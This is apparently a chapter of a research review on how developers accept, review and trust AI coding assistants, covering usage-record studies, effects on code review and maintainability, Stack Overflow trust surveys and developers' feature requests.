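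Developers who had not recently used a language had 9% lower odds of accepting a suggestion in it than those who used it moderately. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, recorded people readily accepting suggestions on tasks that were completely new to them. But the two groups differed, since a Google engineer trying another language has far more experience to draw on than a student facing an unfamiliar task, and knows that a colleague will review the code.

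Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied newer records of about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects at one large technology company. They compared the developer's recent history, the project's recent history and the immediate context for accepted and rejected suggestions.

Usage history was a much better guide than context to whether a suggestion was accepted. Developers were more likely to accept a suggestion if they had accepted a larger share of suggestions over the previous week, if acceptance was already common in the project, or if they received suggestions at longer intervals. The last pattern fits the complaint that frequent suggestions are distracting. The length of the suggestion, its similarity to the preceding code and the time of day made little or no difference.

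The only feature of the immediate context that clearly mattered was the IDE version, with more acceptances in older versions. The company attributes this to its model having fallen behind as libraries changed. But newer versions also came later, so the difference could be due to anything else that changed over the six months, such as the novelty wearing off.

Jiang and colleagues also conclude that developers care more about quality than speed, because developers were more likely to accept suggestions if theirs typically took longer to generate. The evidence for this is weak, because how long each individual suggestion took made no clear difference, and longer suggestions take longer to generate.

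The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict whether developers would accept each suggestion, a technique that tools can use to decide when to show one. The network was right 97.3% of the time, but the published figures imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was still 92.2% accurate. However, it would have hidden about 14% of the suggestions that developers accepted.

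A model like this predicts what the developer will do, regardless of whether it is the right decision. If a developer habitually rejects correct code, the model will learn to hide correct code from them, and they will have fewer chances to discover that their distrust is mistaken.

### From the editor to code review

When an agent writes a whole pull request, there may be no individual suggestion to accept. Researchers then have to study records of the agent's sessions or, as in the studies below, records of the finished changes.

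*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that the company would use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

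The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to rise as use increased. At the April 2026 level of use, the main estimate is a 46% gain in output.

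The size of the effect is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other statistical methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. These methods may understate an effect that grows over time. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, since few companies give AI such favourable conditions.

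The records show little sign that developers split their work into more pull requests, though they had an incentive to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and developers were active on only about one more day a month. In repositories (stores of a project's code and its history) created since 2022, output rose by 44% when developers adopted AI, compared with a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. METR's first trial found a slowdown in mature projects, so the age of the code may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

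Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

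The typical reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, roughly three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. This looks like growing over-reliance, but it may not be, because the records don't show how much of the code reviewers read before approving it.

Interviews reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest a similar order of events elsewhere, with growing numbers of pull requests pushing teams towards AI review. Developers can use AI for review and still make the decision themselves. In the same study, 79% of respondents used it to understand a pull request or guide their own reading, while at most 23% let it write review comments autonomously.

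Code quality did not obviously fall as human review declined at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. The AI reviewers may have caught what people would have caught, people may have been finding little in the reviews they stopped doing, or the problems may not have surfaced yet. The researchers had no data on production failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality.

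Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, measured signs of maintainability in open-source projects. They estimated what happened after a project's first pull request from an agent, separately for 401 projects with no trace of an earlier AI-assisted IDE and 117 that had used one. They compared each group with similar projects that had not adopted agents, but did not compare the two kinds of tool directly.

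| Average change after adopting agents | No earlier AI IDE | Earlier AI IDE |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings from automated code analysis | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Complexity of the code's logic | +35% | +43% |

Agents sped up work only in projects that seemed new to AI, but code became more complex both in those projects and in projects that had already used an AI IDE. The researchers adjusted for project size, so the extra code alone does not explain the increase. Some of it may still have causes other than the agents, because in projects with an earlier AI IDE, complexity was already higher than in the comparison group two months before the first agent pull request. The researchers identified earlier AI use from configuration files, so they would have missed developers who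 used Copilot without leaving one in the project.

These results are compatible with the company's steady quality measures. Teams undo a change when it breaks something, but complicated code can work well and still slow down whoever modifies it a year later.

The results on output are harder to reconcile, because the company's developers had often used Cursor before Claude Code and still produced much more. Timing may explain part of the difference. Most of the open-source projects adopted agents between May and July 2025 and the data end that November, while much of the company's growth came in early 2026, after stronger models were released. The company could also send its extra pull requests to automated review and approval. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that in the larger and more popular open-source projects, sorting and reviewing agents' contributions may have taken as much time as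 the agents saved in writing them.

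## Surveys of what developers say they trust

Researchers can survey thousands of developers to learn the reasons that usage records leave out. But respondents can report only the problems they noticed, and the results can change greatly depending on how a question is worded or who answers it.

### What users complained about in 2023

*A Large-Scale Survey on the Usability of AI Programming Assistants* (Liang, Yang and Myers, 2024) is a useful baseline because its responses date from January 2023, when developers mostly used assistants for inline completion. Of the 410 respondents, 306 had used Copilot and only 25 mentioned ChatGPT, which was then two months old. The researchers invited 10,530 GitHub users who had bookmarked, copied or followed projects related to Copilot or Tabnine, another completion tool, and about 4% replied. They acknowledge that the sample consists largely of enthusiasts.

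Among people who used an assistant at least monthly, 86% rated saving keystrokes as an important reason for using one, 76% finishing tasks faster, and 68% recalling syntax without searching the web. Fewer cared about finding possible approaches to a problem (50%) or cases they had overlooked (36%). In Barke and colleagues' terms, these developers valued acceleration more than exploration.

The main reason respondents gave for using an assistant less than once a month, or never, was that its code did not meet their requirements, either in what it did or in qualities such as security and performance (54%). The next most important reasons were difficulty getting the tool to produce the code they wanted (48%) and time spent debugging or modifying its output (38%). Only 16% considered trouble understanding the code an important reason.

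Users also rated how often they ran into particular problems.

| Problem | Share of users who had it often or always |
|---|---|
| Not knowing which code or comments the tool was using | 30% |
| Giving up on the generated code and writing their own | 28% |
| Trouble controlling the tool | 26% |
| Distracting suggestions | 23% |
| Trouble judging whether the code was correct | 23% |
| Difficulty expressing what they wanted in words | 22% |
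| Difficulty debugging the generated code | 17% |
| Relying on the tool too much | 15% |
| Trouble understanding the generated code | 5.6% |

The most common reason users gave up on generated code was that it did not do what they wanted (43% said this was often the case), followed by unmet requirements (34%). Only 21% often gave up because of too many defects. Code may run without errors and still need to be rewritten, for example if a developer wants a shopping basket function to reject negative quantities and the assistant's version silently changes them to zero.

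The answers about checking are harder to interpret. Most users said they often checked code by scanning for expected keywords or structures (74%), running it (69%) or examining its logic in depth (64%), and about half said they rarely or never had trouble judging correctness. But developers who miss an error don't know they misjudged the code, so they wouldn't report trouble. In the experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, professional developers seldom recognised that their code was insecure. It is therefore better to read the 23% who reported frequent trouble as the share who often felt unsure, rather than the share who often judged wrongly.

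### Differences between programming activities

In *Using AI-Based Coding Assistants in Practice* (2024), Sergeyuk, Golubev and colleagues asked about separate activities instead of programming in general. They analysed answers from 481 programmers recruited through the researchers' social media and a JetBrains mailing list. Nearly half had more than ten years of professional experience, and 84% used at least one assistant.

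Of the five activities, respondents used AI most for implementing new features, where 87.3% used it in at least one stage. About three quarters used it for writing tests, for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and for writing text such as comments and commit messages. Fewer, 65.5%, used it for bug triage, which includes working out where a fault lies. Within these activities, they used AI more for producing or summarising code than for finding the place that needed a change. They enjoyed writing tests and documentation least, and were most willing to hand over those jobs.

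More than half of the programmers (56%) agreed that assistants can provide usable code, but only 39% agreed that the code is accurate and 28% that it meets non-functional requirements such as performance. Only 23% agreed that it is secure, while 40% disagreed. Code can be usable without being accurate if the developer treats it as a draft, as some of Barke and colleagues' participants did when they accepted imperfect blocks to edit.

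The low rating for security can be consistent with the experiments in which people were overconfident about insecure code, because the survey was about AI-written code in general and the experiments were about a program the participant had just finished. A developer can believe that assistants often write insecure code and still not suspect the function on the screen, particularly if it works. General distrust offers little protection unless it leads the developer to check the code at the right moment.

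Sergeyuk and colleagues then asked an open question about what kept people from using AI in the remaining stages of each activity. They sorted 1,559 answers into 20 themes. The most common were that the respondent had no need for AI, that its output was inaccurate, that they didn't trust it or wanted to feel in control, and that it didn't understand the context. Missing context mattered especially in bug triage, where respondents said that finding a fault usually requires a deeper understanding of the code and the business. Some respondents wanted control in the sense of making decisions themselves, whereas developers in the 2023 survey couldn't get the tool to produce the code they wanted. Better models may solve the problem reported in 2023 without changing how much control developers want over decisions.

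### Which complaints lasted

No later survey in this group repeated the 2023 questions with comparable people, so the only evidence of trends is complaints that recur under different wording. The clearest example is wrong or unsuitable output, which was the top reason for non-use in 2023 and one of the main reasons in 2024. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the top frustration was code that was almost right. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026) reports that hallucinations, or false information made up by a model, were the biggest challenge with agents both in its own survey and in Stack Overflow's. Security and privacy worried Stack Overflow's respondents much more than the German ones.

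Developers also continued to discard or rewrite much of the generated code. Many respondents to the 2025 enterprise survey by Vukovic and colleagues kept no more than half of it. In 2023, 44% of the users surveyed by Liang and colleagues said they often used generated code unchanged. That figure is a share of users rather than of code, so the two results cannot show whether developers came to keep more.

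Missing context was still a common complaint in Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), where 63.3% of those asked about challenges for their team said that AI tools lacked context about the code, compared with 30.7% who chose a lack of training. Newer agents can search the project for themselves, but they can't find requirements that were never written down.

Distraction may have become less important. It was not among the four most common themes in the open answers from 2024, and a chat panel doesn't interrupt a developer who is typing. Stack Overflow's 2025 results can't show whether distraction has declined, because it was not an option in the list of frustrations. The complaints about GitHub's next-edit suggestions show that completion still distracts some developers who use it.

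Developers may now have more trouble understanding AI-generated code. In 2023, 5.6% of users often had trouble with this. In 2025, 16.3% of Stack Overflow's respondents listed difficulty understanding how or why the code works as a frustration. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a survey of 116 people published in November 2026, 93.1% said AI had at some point solved a problem for them in a way they didn't understand. These figures don't establish a trend, because "often", "a frustration" and "at some point" are very different thresholds. An increase is plausible, though, since developers who once accepted a single line now often accept several files.

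### Stack Overflow's question about accuracy, 2023 to 2025

Most claims about rising or falling trust come from Stack Overflow's annual survey. In 2023, 3% of respondents who used or planned to use AI tools highly trusted their accuracy, and 39% somewhat trusted it (TechRepublic, *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*, 2023). The combined share was about one point higher in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025 (Stack Overflow, 2025).

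| Trust in the accuracy of AI tools | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly trust | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Somewhat trust | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| Neither (for 2025, the remainder) | 26.6% | 21.6% |
| Somewhat distrust | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Highly distrust | 7.9% | 19.6% |

Between Stack Overflow's 2024 and 2025 surveys, the share of developers who trusted AI output fell from 43.0% to 32.7%, while the share who distrusted it rose from 30.4% to 45.7%. Disappointing experiences with the tools could explain this, but so could a change in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the roughly 37,600 who said they currently used AI. In 2025, Stack Overflow seems to have put its AI questions to non-users as well. That year's question about frustrations included an option for people who don't use AI tools regularly, and 23.5% chose it. On a separate question about attitudes to using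 AI, the "very unfavorable" share rose from 1.2% to 9.6%, which would be odd if the same kind of people had answered both times.

In 2025, 21.5% of respondents did not use AI. If they all answered the trust question and all distrusted AI, then 41.7% of users trusted it (32.7 ÷ 78.5) and 30.8% distrusted it ((45.7 − 21.5) ÷ 78.5). Both figures are within about a point of the 2024 results. The assumption is extreme, since some non-users must have been neutral or even trusting, so trust among users probably did fall, but the fall may have been much smaller than ten points.

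Trust among people learning to code fell from 49.1% to 37.4%. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) attributes part of this drop to a neutral option that it says was new in 2025. But the 2024 results already include that option, and 23.4% of learners chose it, so its introduction can't explain the drop.

Reports of the 2025 survey also give different figures for trust. The results page gives 33%, the sum of "highly" and "somewhat" trust among all respondents. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes a fall from 40% to 29% without stating whom either figure covers. These are most likely the "somewhat trust" answers alone, 40.3% and 29.6%, with the second rounded down. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports both 29% and 33% without explaining the difference.

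Stack Overflow has used the figure of 31% with two opposite meanings. Its *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) gives 31% as the share of developers who *distrusted* AI in 2024. A year later, the company gave 31% as the share who *trusted* AI in 2025. The second use may be a mistake or refer to a subgroup, but it does not match the published total.

The figures for "almost right" code are similarly confused. On the results page, 66% of respondents named "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 45.2% named the extra time needed to debug AI-written code. The company's blog post swapped the two figures. The press release agrees with the results page, so 66% is the figure to use for almost-right code. That is a share of everyone who answered, including people who seldom use AI. If none of those people chose it, the share among regular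 users would be about 86%.

The press release's statement that 75.3% of users "don't trust AI answers" is also misleading. Stack Overflow asked why people would still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks in future, and three quarters said they would do so when they didn't trust AI's answer. Someone who trusts AI nearly all the time could reasonably give that answer too.

### The new question in 2026

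Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how much people trust the output of AI tools or agents as part of their workflow, and 14,304 people chose one of six answers. The question no longer used the earlier scale or the word "accuracy".

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
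| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The company added up the four answers that begin "I trust it", got 87%, and called this a huge increase from 31% the year before. But a developer could be counted as distrusting AI in 2025 and trusting it in 2026 without having changed their mind. Someone who finds that AI-written code is often subtly wrong and checks every line would probably have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 their natural choice would be "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which counts as trust. Someone who lets AI write only throwaway scripts would also be counted as trusting it.

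The old scale had two answers for trust, two for distrust and one in the middle, while the new list has four conditional forms of trust, one form of distrust and no middle option. The mix of respondents probably changed too, because hardly anyone in 2026 chose the option for non-users. Counting only the two answers that mention "many tasks" gives 22.9%, which would instead show a fall from the 33% in 2025, but that comparison would be no more valid than the company's.

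Responses to a question whose wording changed less suggest that attitudes improved modestly. The share of people favourable towards using AI tools rose from 59.7% to 62.0%, and the "very favorable" share from 22.9% to 31.6%. But how much developers like the tools and how much they trust them can change independently, as happened in the diary study by Butler and colleagues.

The new question is still better in one respect, because it lets people say what their trust depends on. For almost half, it depends on how easily they can check the output. This corresponds to *V* in the earlier sum, the time a check takes, whereas the old question about accuracy was closer to *p*, the chance that the output is right. A developer may be happy to build a web page, where one look reveals a mistake, with a model that is right 80% of the time, but unwilling to write code that calculates tax with one that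 is right 95% of the time.

It is debatable whether these surveys measure trust. Trust, as Lee and See define it, involves vulnerability, and a developer who can check the code in seconds is hardly vulnerable. Developers may instead be reporting confidence in their own ability to catch mistakes, and the experiments suggest that this confidence is often too high.

The 48.0% also doesn't measure how many developers verify their code. People could choose only one answer, so someone who trusts AI only for work that is both low-risk and easy to check had to pick between the two conditions. The company's summary combines them, stating that 48% trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks". People who say their trust depends on verification also may not do much of it. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Those who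 described themselves as more careful readers were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) and reported fewer bugs in code they had accepted (−0.53). These are all self-reports, so part of the pattern may come from people describing themselves consistently.

The ways developers use AI are consistent with the idea that checking matters. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI mainly used it to generate code in familiar areas, and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Mistakes in familiar code are easier to spot, and mistakes on a live system are expensive. But developers spend most of their time on familiar code, so the 67% figure might be high even if nobody thought about checking.

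In the 2026 survey, 93% of respondents also said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite sources. Stack Overflow presents this as the way developers verify answers, though it had asked only how important citations were, not whether developers used them. A citation can show where an idea came from, but not that the code works in the developer's own project. Stack Overflow also sells its archive of human answers to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to stress the value of sources.

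### Who answers these surveys

None of these samples is random. Our World in Data, which republishes Stack Overflow's figures on AI use, notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Their views of AI may differ from those of other developers, particularly now that many programmers take simple questions to a chatbot instead. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, because people who still visit may be more sceptical of AI, or they may use it heavily and visit to check its answers.

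A large sample doesn't correct for changes in who replies. With 14,304 answers, the margin of error from chance is less than one percentage point, but that calculation assumes a random sample. A change in the mix of respondents can easily have a larger effect. In 2025, trust was 56% in India and 22% in Germany, and respondents in India made up 7.2% of the total. If that share had been ten points higher and trust within each country had stayed the same, overall trust would have been about 2.5 points higher.

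### A statistical model of trust

A percentage doesn't explain why one developer trusts AI more than another. Choudhuri, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2024), in *What Guides Our Choices?*, tried to model this with a survey of 238 developers at GitHub and Microsoft. They used structural equation modelling, which is useful when researchers can't observe the things they care about directly. Respondents rate several statements about, for example, the quality of a tool's output. The method combines these ratings into one score for each factor, then estimates the relationships among the scores. In simplified form, the model has two parts:

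trust = *a*₁ × quality + *a*₂ × value + *a*₃ × goal fit + other factors + error

intention to use = *b*₁ × trust + *b*₂ × personal traits + error

Each coefficient estimates how strongly two scores are related when the others are held constant. Three factors significantly predicted trust: the quality of the system and its output, its functional value to the developer, and how well it fit the developer's goals. The third resembles the 2023 complaint about code that didn't do what the user wanted. Trust predicted a stronger intention to use the tools, as did some personal traits, including enjoyment of technology for its own sake, confidence in using computers and willingness to take risks. Developers who have the same opinion of the same tool's output may therefore differ in how much they plan to use it.

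This survey was cross-sectional: the researchers measured everything at one time, so they had to take the direction of each relationship from the theory behind their model. Developers may trust a tool because they find its output good, or they may judge its output more kindly because they trust it. Likewise, frequent use may lead people to trust a tool, rather than trust leading them to use it often. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found a weak tendency for heavier users to trust agents more, which fits either account. General enthusiasm for AI could also raise all the scores together, especially since each person rated the supposed causes and effects in the same questionnaire.

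Studies that follow people over time are better evidence of the direction of the effect, but there are few of them. In the three-week diary study, new Copilot users came to find AI tools more useful but did not trust them significantly more. If perceived value quickly raised trust, some increase would be expected. The group was small and the period short, so the result is a reason for caution about the model but does not refute it.

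The model also does not measure whether the output was correct. It measures quality as developers perceive it, so a high score may come from a good tool or from a poor one whose errors nobody noticed. A vendor could raise trust in this sense by making code look better, even if it works no better. Intention to use a tool is also a weak indicator of how carefully people check its output, since a developer may plan to use an agent every day and still read each diff closely.

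## What developers ask for

Surveys of trust measure how developers feel about their tools, but not what would improve them. Researchers have studied what would improve them by interviewing developers, analysing posts on a user forum, showing people mock-ups and asking them to rate possible settings. The complaints and requests they collected are good evidence of where developers have trouble, but weaker evidence of what would solve it.

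### Current users, former users and non-users

Sergeyuk, Koshchenko and colleagues interviewed 35 users of JetBrains products for *Bridging Developer Needs and Feasible Features for AI Assistants in IDEs* (2025). Fifteen were using an AI assistant in their IDE, from JetBrains or another company, 12 had stopped using one, and eight had never started. The study is unusual for including the last two groups.

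The researchers sorted the requests into five areas: improvements to the technology, help with programming tasks, smoother interaction, customisation, and help building skills.

Interviewees wanted to see what context the assistant was sending to the model and to add or remove items by hand. The developer of the basket function could then check whether the prompt included the file that defines `ValidationError`, add it if not, and remove a file of passwords. Interviewees also wanted the assistant to use the whole project as context, so that its code would follow the project's conventions.

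Interviewees also asked for explanations of the output, sources for it, and a mark on AI-written code so that colleagues could find and inspect it. One former user hoped for an assistant reliable enough that they could apply its solutions without double-checking them.

Interviewees liked having chat in the IDE because they didn't have to switch windows. They complained of slow responses, frequent logouts and completion providers whose suggestions interfered with one another, a problem JetBrains has addressed with its common interface for grey text. They wanted to choose the model and to set up the assistant differently for different tasks. Some asked for help writing prompts, or for solutions that appear one step at a time so that they could learn from them.

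Current and former users described similar technical problems, but current users were more likely to look for workarounds and carry on. They were also the most interested in personalisation and in getting several models to work together. Former users were more sceptical and cared more about privacy and about models that run on the company's own machines. Several of them had been happy with their assistant and stopped only because their employer or country restricted it. Several non-users said that learning to use the tools well would take too long. Non-users also cared about developing their own skills and were the only group to raise AI's environmental impact.

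### Betting on which requests vendors would meet

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the odds serve as the group's estimate of how likely each one is. Sergeyuk and colleagues ran one inside JetBrains to see which requests staff expected vendors to meet. From 38 ideas based on the interviews, they chose 12 that had clear definitions and seemed feasible within a year. For each, they asked whether it would appear within six months in JetBrains IDEs, and whether it would appear in any AI development tool. Between December 2024 and June 2025, 102 employees bet virtual coins on these 24 questions. Four expert judges determined the correct answers in July 2025.

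| Requested feature | Appeared in any tool | Forecast | Appeared in JetBrains IDEs | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation across several files | Yes | 98% | Yes | 92% |
| Awareness of the whole project | Yes | 82% | Yes | 41% |
| Code from a sketch | Yes | 90% | No | 10% |
| Marking of AI-written code | Yes | 18% | No | 18% |
| Awareness of business context | Yes | 22% | No | 10% |
| Daily summary of work | Yes | 15% | No | 14% |
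| Proactive documentation | No | 33% | No | 17% |
| Proactive automation | No | 24% | No | 13% |
| Real-time refactoring | No | 19% | No | 8% |
| Proactive optimisation | No | 19% | No | 8% |
| Proactive debugging | No | 6% | No | 8% |
| Brain-computer interface | No | 4% | No | 1% |

The forecasts were right on 20 of the 24 questions, or 83%. Someone who bet against every feature would have been right on 16, or 67%. All four errors were features that shipped after the staff predicted they wouldn't. One of the correct forecasts was probably easy, since GitHub had announced editing across several files two months before the betting opened.

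Employees gave the proactive features low odds of shipping, and none shipped, so the results don't seem to support Sergeyuk and colleagues' conclusion that practitioners underestimated those features. The employees did underestimate how soon other companies would mark AI-written code, use business context and summarise a day's work. The researchers also asked them what would ship, not what would be valuable, so the low odds don't mean that they thought proactive help was a bad idea. The results also don't show that vendors meet half of all requests, because the researchers had picked these 12 partly for feasibility.

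Vendors have since made some progress on the unmet requests. JetBrains' *AI Assistant 2026.1 Help* describes an optional plugin with experimental features that gather context and annotate code without being asked. One summarises code that is hard to read, and another sorts the changes in a diff by importance. They are a step towards proactive documentation, but they don't find bugs or make programs faster.

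The closest match to real-time refactoring is next-edit suggestions, which JetBrains' *AI Assistant* (2026) now includes. GitHub had launched its version five months before the judges made their decisions, so the judges evidently had something broader in mind. Proactive debugging is now available mainly in code review, as at the company He and colleagues studied. But AI reviewers check finished changes, and one of the interviewees wanted warnings while still working.

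Vendors have gone further with marking AI-written code, to which the market gave only an 18% chance. The Cursor Blame feature in Cursor labels each line as written by a person, an agent or the Tab completion model, names the agent's model and summarises the conversation behind the code. It is available only on the Enterprise plan, and an administrator has to switch it on. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft of a common format that would let other companies' tools read such records. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest from teams that needed to trace AI changes (Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace*, 2026).

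More tools now also let developers choose the model. ComponentSource's *IntelliJ IDEA Releases* (2026) lists a November version of IntelliJ IDEA that supports developers' own agents, models and subscriptions.

### What Cursor users post about

*Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) analyses 14,714 posts made on Cursor's official forum from August 2023 to November 2025. The researchers worked out a set of topics from 1,000 posts, then used the language model GPT-5 mini to sort the rest and label posts as positive, neutral or negative.

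| Topic | Share of posts | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions and capabilities | 43.2% | 21% | 41% |
| Usability and access | 27.4% | 14% | 48% |
| Pricing and plans | 9.5% | 8% | 45% |
| Dependability and stability | 5.4% | 12% | 69% |
| General experience | 5.3% | 42% | 22% |
| Performance and resource use | 3.0% | 2% | 89% |
| Comparison with other tools | 2.8% | 13% | 40% |
| Privacy and security | 2.1% | 4% | 49% |
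| Future suggestions | 1.2% | 56% | 7% |

Overall, 44.7% of posts were negative and 17.8% positive. These figures don't measure how satisfied Cursor's users are, because people often visit a product forum when something has gone wrong. The model's sentiment labels matched human judgement on only 81% of a sample, so small differences between topics mean little, but the gap between performance, at 89% negative, and functions, at 41%, is too large to dismiss.

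Most of the positive posts (61%) were in the forum's feature request section. Many people who request features may therefore be fairly happy with what they have, although a language model could also misclassify a polite request as praise.

Context and indexing topped both the list of things users liked and the list of things they disliked. Xue and colleagues take such overlaps to mean that the capabilities users praise also cause the most frustration. But context was the most discussed subtopic, so it would tend to top both lists anyway. Only 34% of posts about it were negative, which is below the forum average. By comparison, 98% of posts about crashes and corrupted data were negative, as were 94% of posts about stalls and slow responses.

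The most-viewed complaints changed over time. In 2023 and much of 2024, they were about setup, login and the interface. Around the start of 2025, when negative posts drew the most attention, they shifted to what the tool could do. Pricing became prominent in the third quarter of 2025, as users complained about unexpected limits and credits running out without a clear explanation. Complaints about reliability followed in the fourth quarter.

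This could mean that Cursor fixed many of its early problems, or that experienced users came to make up more of the forum. A single decision by the company could also cause a burst of complaints about pricing. Setup problems hadn't disappeared, as the share of posts from people who couldn't start using Cursor or had given up rose from 1.0% to 5.4%, though GPT-5 mini assigned these labels too and disagreed with human checkers 14% of the time.

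Xue and colleagues draw six lessons for designers:

- Installation, login and recovery from crashes have to work before the AI can be of any use.
- Users should be able to see and control the context.
- The choice of model and the response time should be predictable.
- Agents should work within limits, and users should be able to inspect and reverse their changes.
- Extensions, terminals and remote development should work as well as in VS Code, the tool that users most often compared with Cursor.
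- Users should be able to see what each request costs.

The lessons are sensible responses to the complaints, but the researchers did not build or test any of them.

### Settings and displays developers say they would use

In *Investigating and Designing for Trust in AI-powered Code Generation Tools*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) explored what an editor could display to help people judge a completion tool. In summer 2022 they interviewed 17 developers at a large technology company, who had little besides their own experience on which to base that judgment. One decided not to read any more multi-line suggestions after finding an early one unhelpful. The researchers then drew up several designs and showed them as animated slides to 12 other developers.

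| Mock-up | What participants liked | What worried them |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of past use and acceptance rates | It could show where the tool helps | The numbers are hard to interpret, and employers could use them to evaluate staff |
| Confidence scores and highlighting of doubtful code | They could direct attention to the code that needs checking | People might accept high-scoring code unread or reject good code with a low score |
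| Panel for the length, timing and scope of suggestions | It would make the tool more predictable | It was unclear what some of the options would do |
| Sliders for choosing context | They could guide the tool to the right answer | Adjusting them could take more time than it saved |

Participants also disagreed about what a score would mean. One pointed out that a suggestion with 20% confidence might need changes to only five lines and still be worth using. Wang and colleagues overstate their findings when they write that the dashboard "proved to be effective" in helping developers form accurate expectations. Nobody had used it, and the researchers say elsewhere that they did not set out to measure effectiveness.

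Developers still want confidence displays. Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable AI Coding Assistants*, asked 56 experienced developers to rate 33 settings and to say whether their current tools had them. The gap between demand and availability was largest for showing a confidence score and for hiding completions below a chosen score. In each case, 87.5% of respondents considered the setting useful, but only about 20% thought their tools had it. Control over response length had the next largest gap, with 91% considering it useful and 29% thinking their tools had it. Choice of model was the most popular setting, at 95%, and 91% already had it. Developers had little interest in telling the assistant their pronouns (21%) or job title (36%).

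Across all the settings, 72.6% of ratings were positive. This figure overstates the raters' enthusiasm, because the researchers counted both "moderately useful" and "very useful" as positive, and the only other option was "not useful". Their published average implies that only about 37% of ratings were "very useful".

Developers may also ask for settings that already exist but that they haven't found. Fewer than half of respondents thought they could specify a preferred programming language or version, although Cursor, for example, lets them do this in a rule. About 9% didn't know that assistants had settings. Koshchenko and colleagues describe options scattered across account pages, IDE menus, project files and prompts, so better organisation may meet some of these requests without new features.

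In design sessions, seven of the respondents arranged the settings on a mock control board. They put 66% of the settings in a main settings window and 14% in a quick-access panel beside the chat, and left out the other 20%. They wanted to set coding style once per project, but six of the seven wanted to switch models quickly between tasks.

### What Microsoft's developers would hand over

Most of these requests are about improving an assistant that writes code. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *To Copilot and Beyond*, looked at the rest of the job. In July 2025 they surveyed 860 Microsoft developers about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role and what they did not want it to handle. Three language models proposed themes and coded the answers, and researchers reviewed the themes. The result is a list of 22 systems. The most requested in each area were:

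| Area | Most requested system | Share of usable answers | A limit developers set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Small, reviewable changes that clear overdue maintenance | 50.1% of 353 | Stop at the agreed scope |
| Design and planning | Turning an accepted design into tasks and a schedule | 30.5% of 223 | Don't assign work to people |
| Quality and risk | Tests for code that has changed | 44.5% of 155 | Don't certify its own tests |
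| Operations | Gathering the evidence behind an alert | 40.6% of 101 | Don't change live systems without oversight |
| Documentation and collaboration | Updating documentation when code changes | 45.9% of 157 | Leave everything as a draft until approved |

The 50.1% for development is a share of the 353 people who wrote a substantive answer, not of the 816 who completed that part of the survey. It represents about 177 people, or 22% of the 816. Others may have wanted the same thing without writing it down.

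When 22 participants in *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) chose from a list what they wanted AI to do, generating tests came first and finding the root cause of problems second. None of them wanted AI to manage permissions.

Throughout the Microsoft answers, developers wanted AI to stay within a stated scope, show where its information came from, flag uncertainty, and have only the access the job required. Choudhuri and colleagues call the overall pattern "bounded delegation", meaning that developers would hand over the tedious work around their craft but keep the craft itself and the final decisions.

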